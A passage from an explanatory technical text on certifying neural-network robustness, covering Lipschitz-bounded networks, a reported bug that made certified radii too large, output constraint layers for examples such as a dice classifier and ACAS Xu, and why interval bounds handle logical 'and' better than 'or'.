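The restriction also reduces what a network can represent. The function |x| has L = 1, and an ordinary network computes it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). Each of the two layers can stretch distances by √2, so the product bound is 2. Scaling each layer down to a factor of 1 would leave only |x|/2. Brau and colleagues describe two remedies: an activation that sorts values instead of setting negative ones to zero, and connections that add a layer's input to its output. Proofs that such networks can approximate every function with L = 1 cover only networks with a single output,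 whereas a classifier has several. Attention layers, the main component of current language models, have no finite L, and Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

Brau and colleagues chose not to rank the methods because the best choice depends on the network, the available memory and the target radius. They report that more data helps. Artificially generated images raised certified accuracy by up to 8%, and one study on CIFAR-10 found a gain of about 5% for each doubling of the training set, so the number of images needed for further gains grows quickly.

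Results for Euclidean balls can't be compared directly with the table's results for cubes. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so the largest cube that fits inside a Euclidean ball of radius 0.24 has ε = 0.24/√3072 ≈ 0.0043, or about 1/255. SortNet avoids this conversion because it controls L for the maximum-coordinate distance. Its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is the highest in the table at ε = 8/255, but at ε = 2/255 it is 56.94%, about eight points below AD-CERT's.

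A certificate can also be invalid because the program computes it incorrectly. A common algorithm for the spectral norm approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates L and makes the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues cite researchers who found such errors in the published code for Leino and colleagues' method. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a Euclidean radius of 1.58, although some of those images had adversarial examples within that distance.

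### Layers that enforce a rule on the output

A constraint layer at the end of a network changes the network's output to satisfy a stated rule. *Quantitative Linear Logic for Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Verification* lists CCN+ (2024) and the Semantic Probabilistic Layer (2022) as methods that ensure a constraint by design in this way.

The dice classifier's strict rule requires exactly one face of each opposite pair, which leaves 8 of the 64 combinations of six faces. A layer can enforce this rule by giving the other 56 combinations a probability of zero and rescaling the rest. The final prediction then obeys the rule for every possible image, whereas the best QLL networks provably obeyed it for inputs near only 14.7% of test images.

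The first rule for the gliding drone is even simpler to enforce. Whenever the drone is at least 2 m above the path, a final step can replace any output below 0.187 with 0.187. Both coordinates are available when the network runs, so this step can check the original condition, y ≥ 2 − x, without the box that distorted the rule during training. But the output may then jump when the drone crosses the 2 m line.

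Some rules allow a non-convex set of outputs, meaning that a point halfway between two allowed outputs may be forbidden. One example is the ACAS Xu rule that "clear of conflict" must not have the highest score. For the scores of "clear of conflict", "weak left" and "weak right", both (5, 6, 0) and (5, 0, 6) are allowed if the remaining two scores are low, but their midpoint (5, 3, 3) is not. The QLL paper names the Disjunctive Refinement Layer (2024) and the Probabilistic Algebraic Layer (2025) as extensions to non-convex constraints.

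None of this makes a classifier robust. The layer can check a rule on a single output from that output alone. However, SR and LR compare the outputs at two inputs, while CR and SCR compare the output with the label of a nearby data point. When the network runs, the layer receives only one input, without the original image or its label. For example, noise could change the dice prediction from faces 1, 2 and 3 to faces 6, 2 and 3, even though both predictions obey the rule.

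SR is an exception when the allowed output range is very narrow. If a final step keeps the drone controller's output between 0.181 and 0.193, no two outputs can differ by more than 0.012, so SR holds with δ = 0.012 for every ε. For a classifier, a range this narrow would make the scores for different classes almost equal.

A layer that moves each output to the nearest point of a fixed convex set preserves robustness the network already has, because it never increases the Euclidean distance between two outputs. If the network before it has a Lipschitz constant of at most L, the combined network keeps that limit and its outputs always lie in the set. With a non-convex set, the Lipschitz limit can fail, because two almost identical outputs can have nearest points in the set that are far apart.

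### Range and cost compared

The table compares these methods with a constraint loss evaluated at an input found by PGD.

| Method | What it guarantees | Properties it can handle | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint loss with PGD | nothing until a verifier checks the network | comparisons of outputs joined by "and", "or" and "not", over a box of inputs | often fails verification |
| Certified training | CR around each image for which the bound or a verifier succeeds | mainly CR; also SCR and SR | clean accuracy and verification time |
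| Lipschitz network | LR everywhere, and CR where the lead is large enough | LR, SR and CR | restricted layers; mostly Euclidean distance |
| Constraint layer | the rule at every input | rules on a single output | no robustness to perturbations |

### Interval bounds for logical formulas

Constraint losses cover the widest range of properties. In the framework of Flinkow and colleagues, IBP could in principle replace the PGD search. IBP accepts any box of inputs and can bound the loss of each comparison over the whole box. If the logic's rules for "and" and "or" never lower the total when one part's loss increases, applying those rules to the parts' upper bounds gives an upper bound on the loss of the whole formula. DL2 and QLL both meet this condition.

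In STL, raising the loss of one part of an "and" can lower the loss of the whole "and". Substituting upper bounds for the parts' losses can therefore give a result below the true loss, so a certificate computed this way would be unsound.

Bounds also lose more information for an "or" than for an "and". An "and" holds throughout a box exactly when each of its parts does, so a program can check the parts separately. CR is an "and" of comparisons, which makes it well suited to certified training. But an "or" can hold throughout a box even if none of its parts does. Suppose "weak left" scores higher than "clear of conflict" in one half of the box and "weak right" does in the other half. The ACAS Xu rule then holds throughout the box, but a program can't prove it from separate bounds because neither comparison holds in both halves. Splitting the box in two would solve the problem in this case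 but require computing twice as many bounds.
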